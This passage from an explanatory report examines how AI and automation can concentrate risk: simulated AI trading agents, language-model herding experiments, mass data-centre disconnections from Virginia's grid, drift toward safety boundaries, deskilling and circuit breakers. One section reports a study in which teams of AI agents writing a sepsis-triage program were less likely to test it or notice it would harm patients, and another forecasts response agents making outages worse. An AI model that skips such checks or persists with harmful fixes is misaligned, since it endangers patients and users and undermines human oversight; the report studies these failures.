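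An agent that favors one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents with the same opinions crowd into the same companies but don't all leave the market. A general sell-off happens when risk rules require all agents to hold fewer shares at the same time. Those rules depend on the same volatility whichever model an agent uses.

Kohli then tested several remedies on identical simulated markets, with agents managing 5% of the market:

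| Remedy | Change in the size of rare falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | None (±5%) |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| Random noise in the agents' views | Up to +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' trades when their total is high | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The best single remedy depends on the rule. For rules that react to volatility, different settings cut the falls by 65%, and slower trading cut them by 19%. For rules that react to losses, slower trading cut the falls by 34%, while the effect of different settings was too small to distinguish from zero.

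Concentration matters much more when a provider makes a mistake. Kohli gave the agents of one provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it had 10%. When the agents of every provider had the false view, the market fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

The evidence that concentration causes crowding is weaker than Kohli's conclusions suggest. Stronger views increased crowding, and more personal advice reduced it by 10% to 15%. But moving from one dominant provider to ten equal ones reduced it by only 1%, which is within the margin of error, or by 5% when the agents held stronger views. This is probably because the simulated models give such similar advice that changing provider makes little difference.

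Agents hardly changed the market on ordinary days. Annual volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. But when Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, a 40% fall became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The combined remedy reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points. In a replay of 2008, the market's lowest point was slightly higher with agents than without them, because they sold early and bought again before the market reached the bottom. The model therefore supports the claim that AI makes large accidents relatively more common, at least for fast crashes.

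These results come from a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who would profit by buying from panicking agents, and nobody yet has data on how real agents of this kind trade in large numbers. But the distinction between shared models and shared rules is useful even if the percentages are wrong. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, provider concentration did not help predict the size of rare falls. Figures on suppliers, such as those in the Bank of England's survey, may therefore show how far one provider's error would reach but give little warning of a general sell-off.

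### Do language models follow the crowd?

Some evidence suggests that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment on herding, using language models in place of finance professionals. Traders herd when they ignore their private information and copy others.

Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the simpler version, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, so following one's own signal is always best. Hansen and Lee report that people followed their own signal in 46% of decisions and language models in 61%. People herded in about 5% of decisions, and the models never did.

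In the other version, the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, and copying is sometimes the best choice. The models followed their own signal 97% of the time, compared with 51% for people, and again never herded. But this was partly a failure of reasoning. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. A trader with a bad signal should still have bought, because the earlier trades implied a value of 83. Claude 3.7 ignored those trades, calculated a value of 30 and chose to sell.

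When the researchers told the models how to maximise their profits, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. All of this herding was rational, but it still makes traders act alike. The models in the experiment are now old, and newer ones may work out for themselves when it pays to follow the crowd. The low rate of herding could therefore reflect a weakness of early models.

Traders that never copy each other can still make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee tested this, in effect, by changing the colours of the signals. The models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were swapped. In a quarter of decisions after the swap, they did the opposite of what their signals implied. If thousands of traders used such a model, they could all buy on bad news without observing one another. The experiment is good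 evidence against contagion among these particular models, but it provides little evidence about shared causes.

Results from whole markets are less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models that trade with one another, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that models seeking to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile. This is compatible with Hansen and Lee's findings, because feedback through prices can produce a bubble even if no trader deliberately copies another.

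Large losses depend on how similarly traders behave in a crisis, which may differ from how similarly they behave on an ordinary day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

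## Data centres that leave the electricity grid together

Data centres with similar protective settings can all stop drawing power at once, just as traders who follow the same risk rule can all sell at once. On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia switched to their backup supplies and took about 3,800 megawatts of demand off the grid in less than two minutes. That is roughly what 1.1 million average customers use.

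### Why losing customers is dangerous

A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. In North America, the generators spin in step to produce current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the load on the remaining generators increases, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When customers disconnect, the load drops, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

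The voltage rises too. Current flowing through long lines lowers the voltage, so utilities install capacitors to raise it. If the current suddenly drops, the lines lower the voltage less, but the capacitors keep raising it. Other equipment may then disconnect to protect itself, as generators did one after another in Spain in 2025.

A sudden loss of demand can therefore be as dangerous as a loss of generation. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of an earlier event in Virginia, planners have historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale.

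### 22 July 2026

*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, and Dominion, the local utility. Badly tightened bolts apparently caused a connection on a 230-kilovolt line to overheat. A wire then pulled out of its sleeve, causing a short circuit. Protective equipment cut off the line within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second.

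Automatic switches then reconnected the line several times. Utilities set them to do this because many short circuits clear by themselves, for example when a branch falls away. This one had not cleared, so each reconnection caused another dip in voltage.

Data centres have batteries or flywheels to carry their computers through a dip in voltage, and diesel generators for longer disturbances. Within 24 seconds of the first short circuit, sites drawing 2,970 MW had left the grid. Another 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes this second wave to the high voltage that the first had caused. If so, each megawatt in the first wave led to the loss of 0.37 more, and the event was a small cascade as well as a shared failure. But two attempts to reconnect the line also failed in the 15 seconds before the second wave, and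 the dips they caused may have set off part of it.

Reports give several sizes for the event because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,970 MW | The first wave |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across all of PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | The two waves added together |

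The usual figure of 3.8 GW matches the fall in demand across PJM, and the 3.9 GW in PJM's later statements matches the fall in Dominion's area. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, gives "more than 3 GW", which seems to be an early, cautious estimate of the whole loss. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3 GW, which is closer to the first wave alone. The exact sequence is uncertain because PJM recorded its lowest demand almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave.

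The surplus power first flowed to neighbouring grids, raising the flow out of PJM's area by about 3,200 MW within 30 seconds. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. To lower the voltage, automatic protection and Dominion's operators disconnected capacitors, which raise it, and the utility switched on reactors, which reduce it.

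Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM now wants large data centres to stay connected indefinitely at frequencies up to 61.2 Hz, so the peak was 8% of the way from the normal 60 Hz to that limit. Voltage was the more pressing problem because it may have caused a second group of customers to disconnect.

Very little failed other than the line itself. The protective equipment cleared every short circuit as designed, no circuit breaker stuck, and the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. One data centre fed current back into the short circuit, but most of the equipment did what its owners had set it to do.

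PJM said in August that the event had no significant effect on reliability. In November, when asking for new rules, it described such events as serious threats. Both statements can be true, because a grid can absorb one loss easily and still be at risk from a larger one. But the later wording also suited PJM's request.

### Three dips in a minute

The earlier event is better understood, because NERC, the North American reliability regulator, discussed it with the data centres' owners. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Attempts to reconnect the line produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut the nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, left the grid.

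A typical battery system would have powered the computers through each dip and then returned them to the grid. But equipment at some sites also counts the dips, and three within a minute usually switch the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

Each of these safeguards makes sense separately. The utility re-energises a line after a fault because most faults are brief, and the data centre disconnects because its owner takes repeated voltage dips as a sign of trouble on the grid. Together they turned one broken part into a large loss of demand, a good example of Perrow's interactive complexity.

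Counting schemes may also have contributed in 2026, since the line had already short-circuited at least three times before the first wave. The preliminary findings attribute the disconnections to how data centres respond to voltage disturbances, but do not identify a counting scheme.

NERC published its review in January 2025. The next month, Virginia lost about another 1,500 MW of data-centre load in a similar way, and the loss in 2026 was two and a half times as large. Knowing the cause was evidently not enough to prevent further losses, because data-centre owners, whom NERC's standards did not cover, controlled the settings.

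### Was it an AI accident?

Backup equipment disconnected the data centres in response to voltage changes, without any decision by an AI model. It would have done the same whether the computers behind it were training a model or streaming films. NERC (2026) has also reviewed how cryptocurrency mines reduce their demand after ordinary faults, and the 2024 review mentions similar incidents at oil and gas sites.

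The sites disconnected together because they had similar settings and were exposed to the same voltage dips, which makes this a common-cause failure. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the data centres "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". A sensitive setting is a cheap way for an owner to protect expensive computers, but when many sites disconnect at once, everyone else bears the consequences.

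AI contributed only by using electricity, and PJM and Dominion do not say how much of the lost demand was for AI. Dominion says the two affected areas handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, so much of their computing is probably for other purposes. Improving the models' behaviour would not have kept any site connected, so calling this an AI failure would also suggest the wrong remedy.

Wind and solar power are a closer precedent. Their electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason, and PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

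### Power swings from AI training

Training an AI model can disturb the electricity grid even when nothing has gone wrong. A training run divides one calculation among thousands of chips, which compute at high power and then pause together to exchange results. The site's power demand can rise and fall with each step, and drop sharply if the run stops.

Demand swings much more when devices switch together than when they switch independently. Suppose 10,000 devices each use 10 kilowatts half the time and none the other half. Their total demand almost always stays within about 1 MW of 50 MW if they switch independently, but jumps between zero and 100 MW if they switch together. Real chips don't drop to zero, but a large site can still produce swings that thousands of ordinary customers would not. If those swings match the frequency at which distant generators naturally oscillate against one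 another, they could also build up into a wider oscillation.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations" that develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. Utility Dive quotes an earlier NERC warning about rapid swings both in typical operation and after faults. Both warnings concern large loads in general, so they are weak evidence of how much trouble AI training causes.

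The term "AI accident" fits this mechanism better than it fits the Virginia events, because the mechanism depends on how the software schedules its work. The remedies also differ. Batteries can smooth the site's demand, and programs can keep the chips busy during pauses, but staying connected through a voltage dip would not help.

### Rules for staying connected

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven actions for utilities, planners and grid operators, including collecting each site's protection settings, testing new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with data centres. The organisations had to report on their progress with these actions by 3 August but face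 no penalty for ignoring them.

In July, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (FERC, 2026). Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. Under NERC's plans as of August, owners and operators of computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to register with NERC, and utilities would have to set connection requirements for those sites. This first phase would not specify how severe a disturbance a site must ride through (stay connected during), but NERC expects to add that in 2027.

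Texas moved sooner. Its grid operator, ERCOT, proposed ride-through rules in November 2025 for large sites where computing makes up at least half of demand, according to slides from NERC (2026). Texas has since adopted them. Henry says the rules also limit how quickly demand may return after a disturbance, and that a draft NERC paper recommends them as a baseline for the rest of the continent.

PJM's proposal covers sites of 50 MW or more and would take effect on 16 January 2027, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, gives these limits:

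| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | Half a second |
| Below 50% | A quarter of a second |

A site could reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip, but would have to restore at least 90% of it within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also prohibits sites from leaving the grid just because they have counted a certain number of dips. If equipment makes counting unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

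These rules would have covered the 2024 event. The longest dip lasted about a quarter of the time allowed. There were six dips in 82 seconds, though a seventh could still have sent some sites to backup power. PJM says the rules would also have reduced the effects of the 2026 event, which is plausible for the same reasons.

However, sites would still share a threshold under the rules. If most owners choose the minimum settings, a short circuit that lasts slightly longer than a quarter of a second, perhaps because a breaker sticks, could disconnect nearly all the sites in an area at once. Ordinary faults would cause far fewer losses, but the rare loss could be very large. Utilities can set stricter limits under the draft, and varying the settings above the minimum would reduce the risk, as it does for trading rules.

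### How much demand could leave at once

How large a loss of demand a grid can bear depends on where the demand disappears, which generators are running and how much equipment is available to absorb the excess voltage. In the May alert, NERC told planners to work out which losses of computing demand would break their planning limits. It had found that the industry generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with these risks, so planners in many areas probably did not know which losses those were.

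In the July event, PJM absorbed the loss of 3.8% of its demand on a summer morning. The same loss would be a larger share of demand on a mild spring night, when other customers use less electricity but data centres use almost as much as usual. Dominion puts the maximum demand of the two affected areas at about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. Around 60% of that combined maximum disconnected in July, and a fault that made every site there disconnect could remove up to 6,400 MW.

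PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If a future event disconnected the same share of that total as in July 2026, the grid would lose about 15 GW of demand. This estimate is pessimistic because new sites will be spread over a wider area and may have to meet the new rules from the start. But there have been three events in two years, the latest far larger than the others. This pattern fits a frequency–severity curve that is extending to larger events as demand grows, even if the faults that start them become no more common.

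## Lost slack and drift toward the safety boundary

Data-centre owners in Virginia chose sensitive settings to protect their own computers, but together they unintentionally created a risk to the grid. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that large accidents tend to develop this way, as many people make sensible adjustments to their own work. The premise that firms realise savings from automation by reducing their safety margins concerns adjustments of this kind.

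### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and the work is unsafe and an accident can happen if it crosses the third. People keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which he compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. But managers favour the variations that cost less, and staff favour those that take less effort. Both pressures push work toward the third boundary in a gradual movement called drift.

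People notice quickly when money or time runs short. The safety boundary is much harder to see, because a dangerous system usually has several defences, and nothing visible happens when one lapses. Suppose a company introduces ten serious software faults a year, and a fault causes an accident only if it gets past three independent checks, each of which misses one fault in 20. An accident happens about once in 800 years. If one check becomes a formality that catches nothing, that rises to once in 40 years, yet the company still has a 78% chance of going the next decade without an accident. If a second check lapses, an accident happens about every two years.

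One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes also includes excess passengers, overloaded lorries, the design of the berth and pressure to save time. Different people had made the decisions behind these causes, and none could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen thought preventing the final mistake in such a case would only delay the accident until something else set it off.

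In the branching model, drift can raise λ while the number of initial faults stays the same. In the OPA model of the power grid, growing demand similarly uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts an upgrade.

Widening the safety margin may not help for long. Rasmussen mentions radar and anti-lock brakes as improvements that people offset by changing their behaviour. Safety campaigns help only while they continue. He considers it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

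### Normalisation of deviance and related ideas

Rasmussen explains why practice moves toward the boundary, but the people involved may not be alarmed by it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why in *System Effects*, which compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had broken off and struck the shuttle on flights before the Columbia accident. Engineers recorded both problems and came to accept them, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

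The warnings were easy to misread. A flight with no damage might follow one with damage, which suggested that a repair had worked. Some damage happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected it again, and some was so common that it seemed normal. Staff had also followed the rules, so they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

NASA had completed 24 shuttle launches without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen 38% of the time. The record was therefore weak evidence of safety, although it must have felt convincing to people who had worked on those flights.

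In *The ETTO Principle*, the psychologist Erik Hollnagel describes an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off that people make many times a day, because time spent preparing and checking is time not spent doing the work. The same shortcuts explain why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly. A team can also become more thorough, for example after a scare, so drift requires many of these choices to favor the same side.

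According to David Woods's law of stretched systems, people use improvements to increase output. A hospital with a faster scanner books more patients, and its staff are soon as busy as before. In *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods says that systems need such adaptations to function, but that unmanaged ones can make them brittle. Of these ideas, his applies most directly to AI, because it predicts that time-saving tools will not give people more spare time.

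### The ironies of automation

Automation can also erode the skills of the operators who remain. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) observes that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators then have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, which is usually when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual. But skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may perform like a beginner when taking over.

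Operators also lose track of the state of the process. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control has no time for that. Monitoring does not solve the problem, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault until it is too late for the operator to correct it by hand.

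Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process manually for part of each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. A company that automates to save on staff has little reason to spend the savings on training.

### From freed capacity to weaker checks

Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

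1. Automation frees time and staff.
2. Competition turns them into faster work or lower staffing.
3. Checks weaken.
4. People take the lack of accidents as evidence of safety.

The first step is well supported in software, where Walker reports that AI has helped engineers write and improve code dramatically faster. Companies seem to be using much of that speed to produce more code, which supports the second step. It is less clear whether grid operators or banks have cut control-room staff because of AI.

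The evidence for the third step is thinner, because Walker gives no figures for the strain that faster coding puts on review. A simple queue model shows why the strain could appear suddenly. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a day and 80 arrive at random times, an average of four are waiting or under review. If 95 arrive, the average is 19. The team can then hire reviewers, accept delays or review less carefully, and only the last weakens the check. In CircleCI's August data, test success was recovering from a five-year low, which suggests that at least some teams have adapted.

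### Do people lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

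In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by 31% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

The doctors may have lost skill or become less attentive, but they may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The law of stretched systems would predict this rise, but a rise at four clinics over one winter could have other causes. Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of the later colonoscopies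 without AI, and practice of that kind is close to Bainbridge's own remedy.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
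|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This interval excludes the Polish study's central estimate of a 31% fall, but both studies are compatible with a fall of 11% to 24%. AI had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

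*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in the Polish study. Given the Polish and Norwegian results, doctors may lose skill within a few months, but this is unproven. Neither study tests what happens after ten years, or to doctors who have never worked without AI. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about automated plants. The first supervisors could rely on skills they had learned through manual work, but later generations could not be expected to have them.

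Even if doctors did lose skill, the AI would not be harmful overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's detection rate was 8 points higher than before AI when the system worked, and 6 points lower when it failed. If it failed one day in ten, the clinic would still do better on average. But an outage at a shared supplier would lower detection at every clinic it serves on the same day. Similarly, AI in a power grid or payments network could reduce everyday errors while weakening the response to rare large failures.

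### Agents that leave the checking to others

AI agents can also check less when they work in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same jobs, with every agent running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

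The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Meeting the first target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams of agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves when working alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

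Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar in the sepsis teams, which were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The model that labelled the behaviours was given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

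Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Each agent's work could look acceptable while nobody was looking after the safety of the whole program, as with the decisions behind the Zeebrugge disaster.

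This is good evidence that dividing work among agents can weaken checks, at least among Claude models on simulated tasks. It is not evidence of drift, because the gap appeared within single runs, without competition or a long record of success to encourage complacency.

### When an agent responds first

In software operations, an engineer on call traditionally gets an alert when something breaks. Boris Tane proposes that AI agents respond first and call a person only if they cannot solve the problem, and he has founded a company based on this idea. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that some companies will do this and that the agents will fix many incidents.

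Hochstein worries about incidents that an agent misjudges. The agent keeps trying to repair the system and makes it worse, and people join only after several failed attempts. They have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes. If agents handled 95 of a team's 100 incidents a year, the engineers would get practice on only five, probably the hardest ones.

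This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of such an outage. But the forecast follows closely from Bainbridge's argument, and operators at Three Mile Island and Knight Capital also made matters worse before they understood the problem. Woods goes further, complaining to Walker that companies are cutting out checks. He thinks slack is already disappearing, but he gives no measurements that would separate the effects of AI from those of other cost-cutting.

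### Are AI developers drifting?

In the last step of the argument, people treat a record without accidents as proof of safety. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers face the same conditions as NASA before Challenger. Competition discourages delay, each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer, and warnings may not reach the people who decide. Companies also largely define and run the safety evaluations that are supposed to constrain them.

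Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They suggest checking over several years whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' releases, which would point to drift. They have not yet carried out this test.

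Barkett and colleagues use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as historical cases, all of which ended in disaster. Such cases can show how drift works but, as they say, not how often it leads to failure. Many organisations under similar pressure may have corrected themselves and gone unstudied. The paper examines companies that develop AI, whereas a bank or utility that uses their models may have stronger checks of its own.

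### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation is the best counterexample to the idea that pressure to save money must reduce safety. Airlines have competed intensely since the 1970s and airliners have become far more automated, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen sharply.

Better engines and weather forecasts helped too, which makes it hard to say how much any one condition contributed. But aviation has several that work directly against drift:

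| Condition | Commercial aviation | AI-dependent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of near misses | An anonymous, no-fault reporting system | Utilities must report large blackouts, but many near misses stay inside companies |
| Independent investigation | In the US, an agency separate from the regulator and the industry | An expert panel investigated the 2025 blackout, but Microsoft investigated its own 2026 outage |
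| Approval before use | Regulators certify aircraft designs | AI developers largely run their own safety evaluations |
| Practice for failures | Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators | Grid operators also rehearse them, but software teams mostly set their own standards |

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when oversight and training weaken. Boeing modified an existing aircraft instead of designing a new one, partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training. It added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. This is one case, but it supports the view that oversight and training, as well as automation, helped make flying safe.

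Aviation is less reassuring about the largest accidents. Aircraft fly separately, so one crash rarely causes another, and the number of people on board usually limits the deaths. Automation that prevents crashes can therefore rarely cause larger ones. A power grid or cloud service could meet every condition in the table and still have failures that spread much further than a single crash.

### Finding drift before an accident

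After an accident, investigators know which warnings to look for. Beforehand, the same warnings are mixed with many others that no accident will follow, and a shortcut may be a real improvement. Anyone who calls every saving "drift" will seem right after each accident, but will have misjudged all the companies that made savings and never had one.

Measuring the defences is easier than waiting for them to fail. A company can record how long its staff take to regain control in a drill, how much spare capacity it has at peak times, and how often reviewers reject a change. It can also plant harmless faults and count how many the reviewers catch. In the earlier example, a working check would catch about 19 of 20 planted faults and a lapsed one would catch almost none, so one test could reveal a lapse that might take decades to show up in the accident record.

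Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so companies should plant test faults in the work under review, not in the automation that operators depend on. A company can also plant only the kinds of fault it has already thought of. To prepare people for other faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching them general strategies and having them practise on unfamiliar problems. This training takes staff time, which competition tends to reduce.

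## Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling

A circuit breaker stops activity or cuts a connection once some measurement passes a threshold. It acts after a failure has begun to spread, whereas training staff and planting test faults help a company catch errors before they do harm. Share markets, power grids and computing services rely on circuit breakers, so the premise that safeguards do not keep pace with AI depends partly on whether these devices will still work.

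### What a cap does to a heavy tail

Suppose the losses from a system's accidents follow a power law with α = 1, and the smallest loss is 1. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then 1/x for x ≥ 1. If a breaker limits every loss to c, the expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve from 0 to c. The part from 0 to 1 contributes 1, because every loss is at least 1, and the part from 1 to c contributes ln c, so the expected loss is 1 + ln c.

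When α = 1, the expected loss is 14.8 with a cap of a million and 5.6 with a cap of 100. The lower cap affects only one accident in 100 but reduces the expected loss by 62%. When α = 2, the expected loss is 2 − 1/c, where c is the cap, and the same change lowers it only from 2.00 to 1.99.

Stopping also causes losses. If each stop adds a loss of s, and one accident in c reaches the breaker's threshold c, the average loss per accident is 1 + ln c + s/c, which is smallest when c = s. For example, if a stop adds a loss of 10, the breaker should act when the accident's loss reaches 10, which gives an average of 4.3. A threshold that is too low can be worse than one that is too high. Setting it at 100 raises the average to 5.7, but setting it at 2 raises it to 6.7, because half of all accidents then cause a stop.

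The formula also leaves out losses that the breaker shifts elsewhere. If half of the prevented loss occurs elsewhere, a cap of 100 leaves an expected loss of 10.2 instead of 5.6. When data centres disconnected from Virginia's grid in July 2026, their breakers protected the owners but shifted the disruption to everyone else on the grid.

### How stock exchanges stop trading

American exchanges halt trading in all shares and share options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close.

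| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, on the same terms |
| 20% | The market closes for the rest of the day |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges arrived at these numbers by trial and error. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, they agreed to halt trading for an hour if it fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October a fall of 4.54% was enough to halt trading. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later the second trigger closed the market for the day.

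Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pointed out that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the triggers at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too wide to halt trading in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. The present levels date from 2012.

Individual shares have price bands, which stop them from trading too far above or below their average price over the previous few minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $100, for example, nobody can sell for less than $95. If the price stays at the edge of its band, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Such bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010.

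### 24 August 2015

The bands were severely tested one morning when fear about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 trading halts that day. Markets Media reports an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, that more than 1,000 halts, about 85% of the total, were in exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. The Trade puts the number of funds and similar products halted at 327, an average of about three halts each.

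Some funds also traded far below the value of the shares they owned. Normally, if a fund costs $45 and the shares it owns are worth $50, traders buy the fund and sell those shares until the gap closes. They can't do that safely when some of the shares have stopped trading, because nobody knows what those are worth. A pause in a few shares therefore removes buyers from every fund that holds them, making those funds more likely to fall to the edge of their own price bands.

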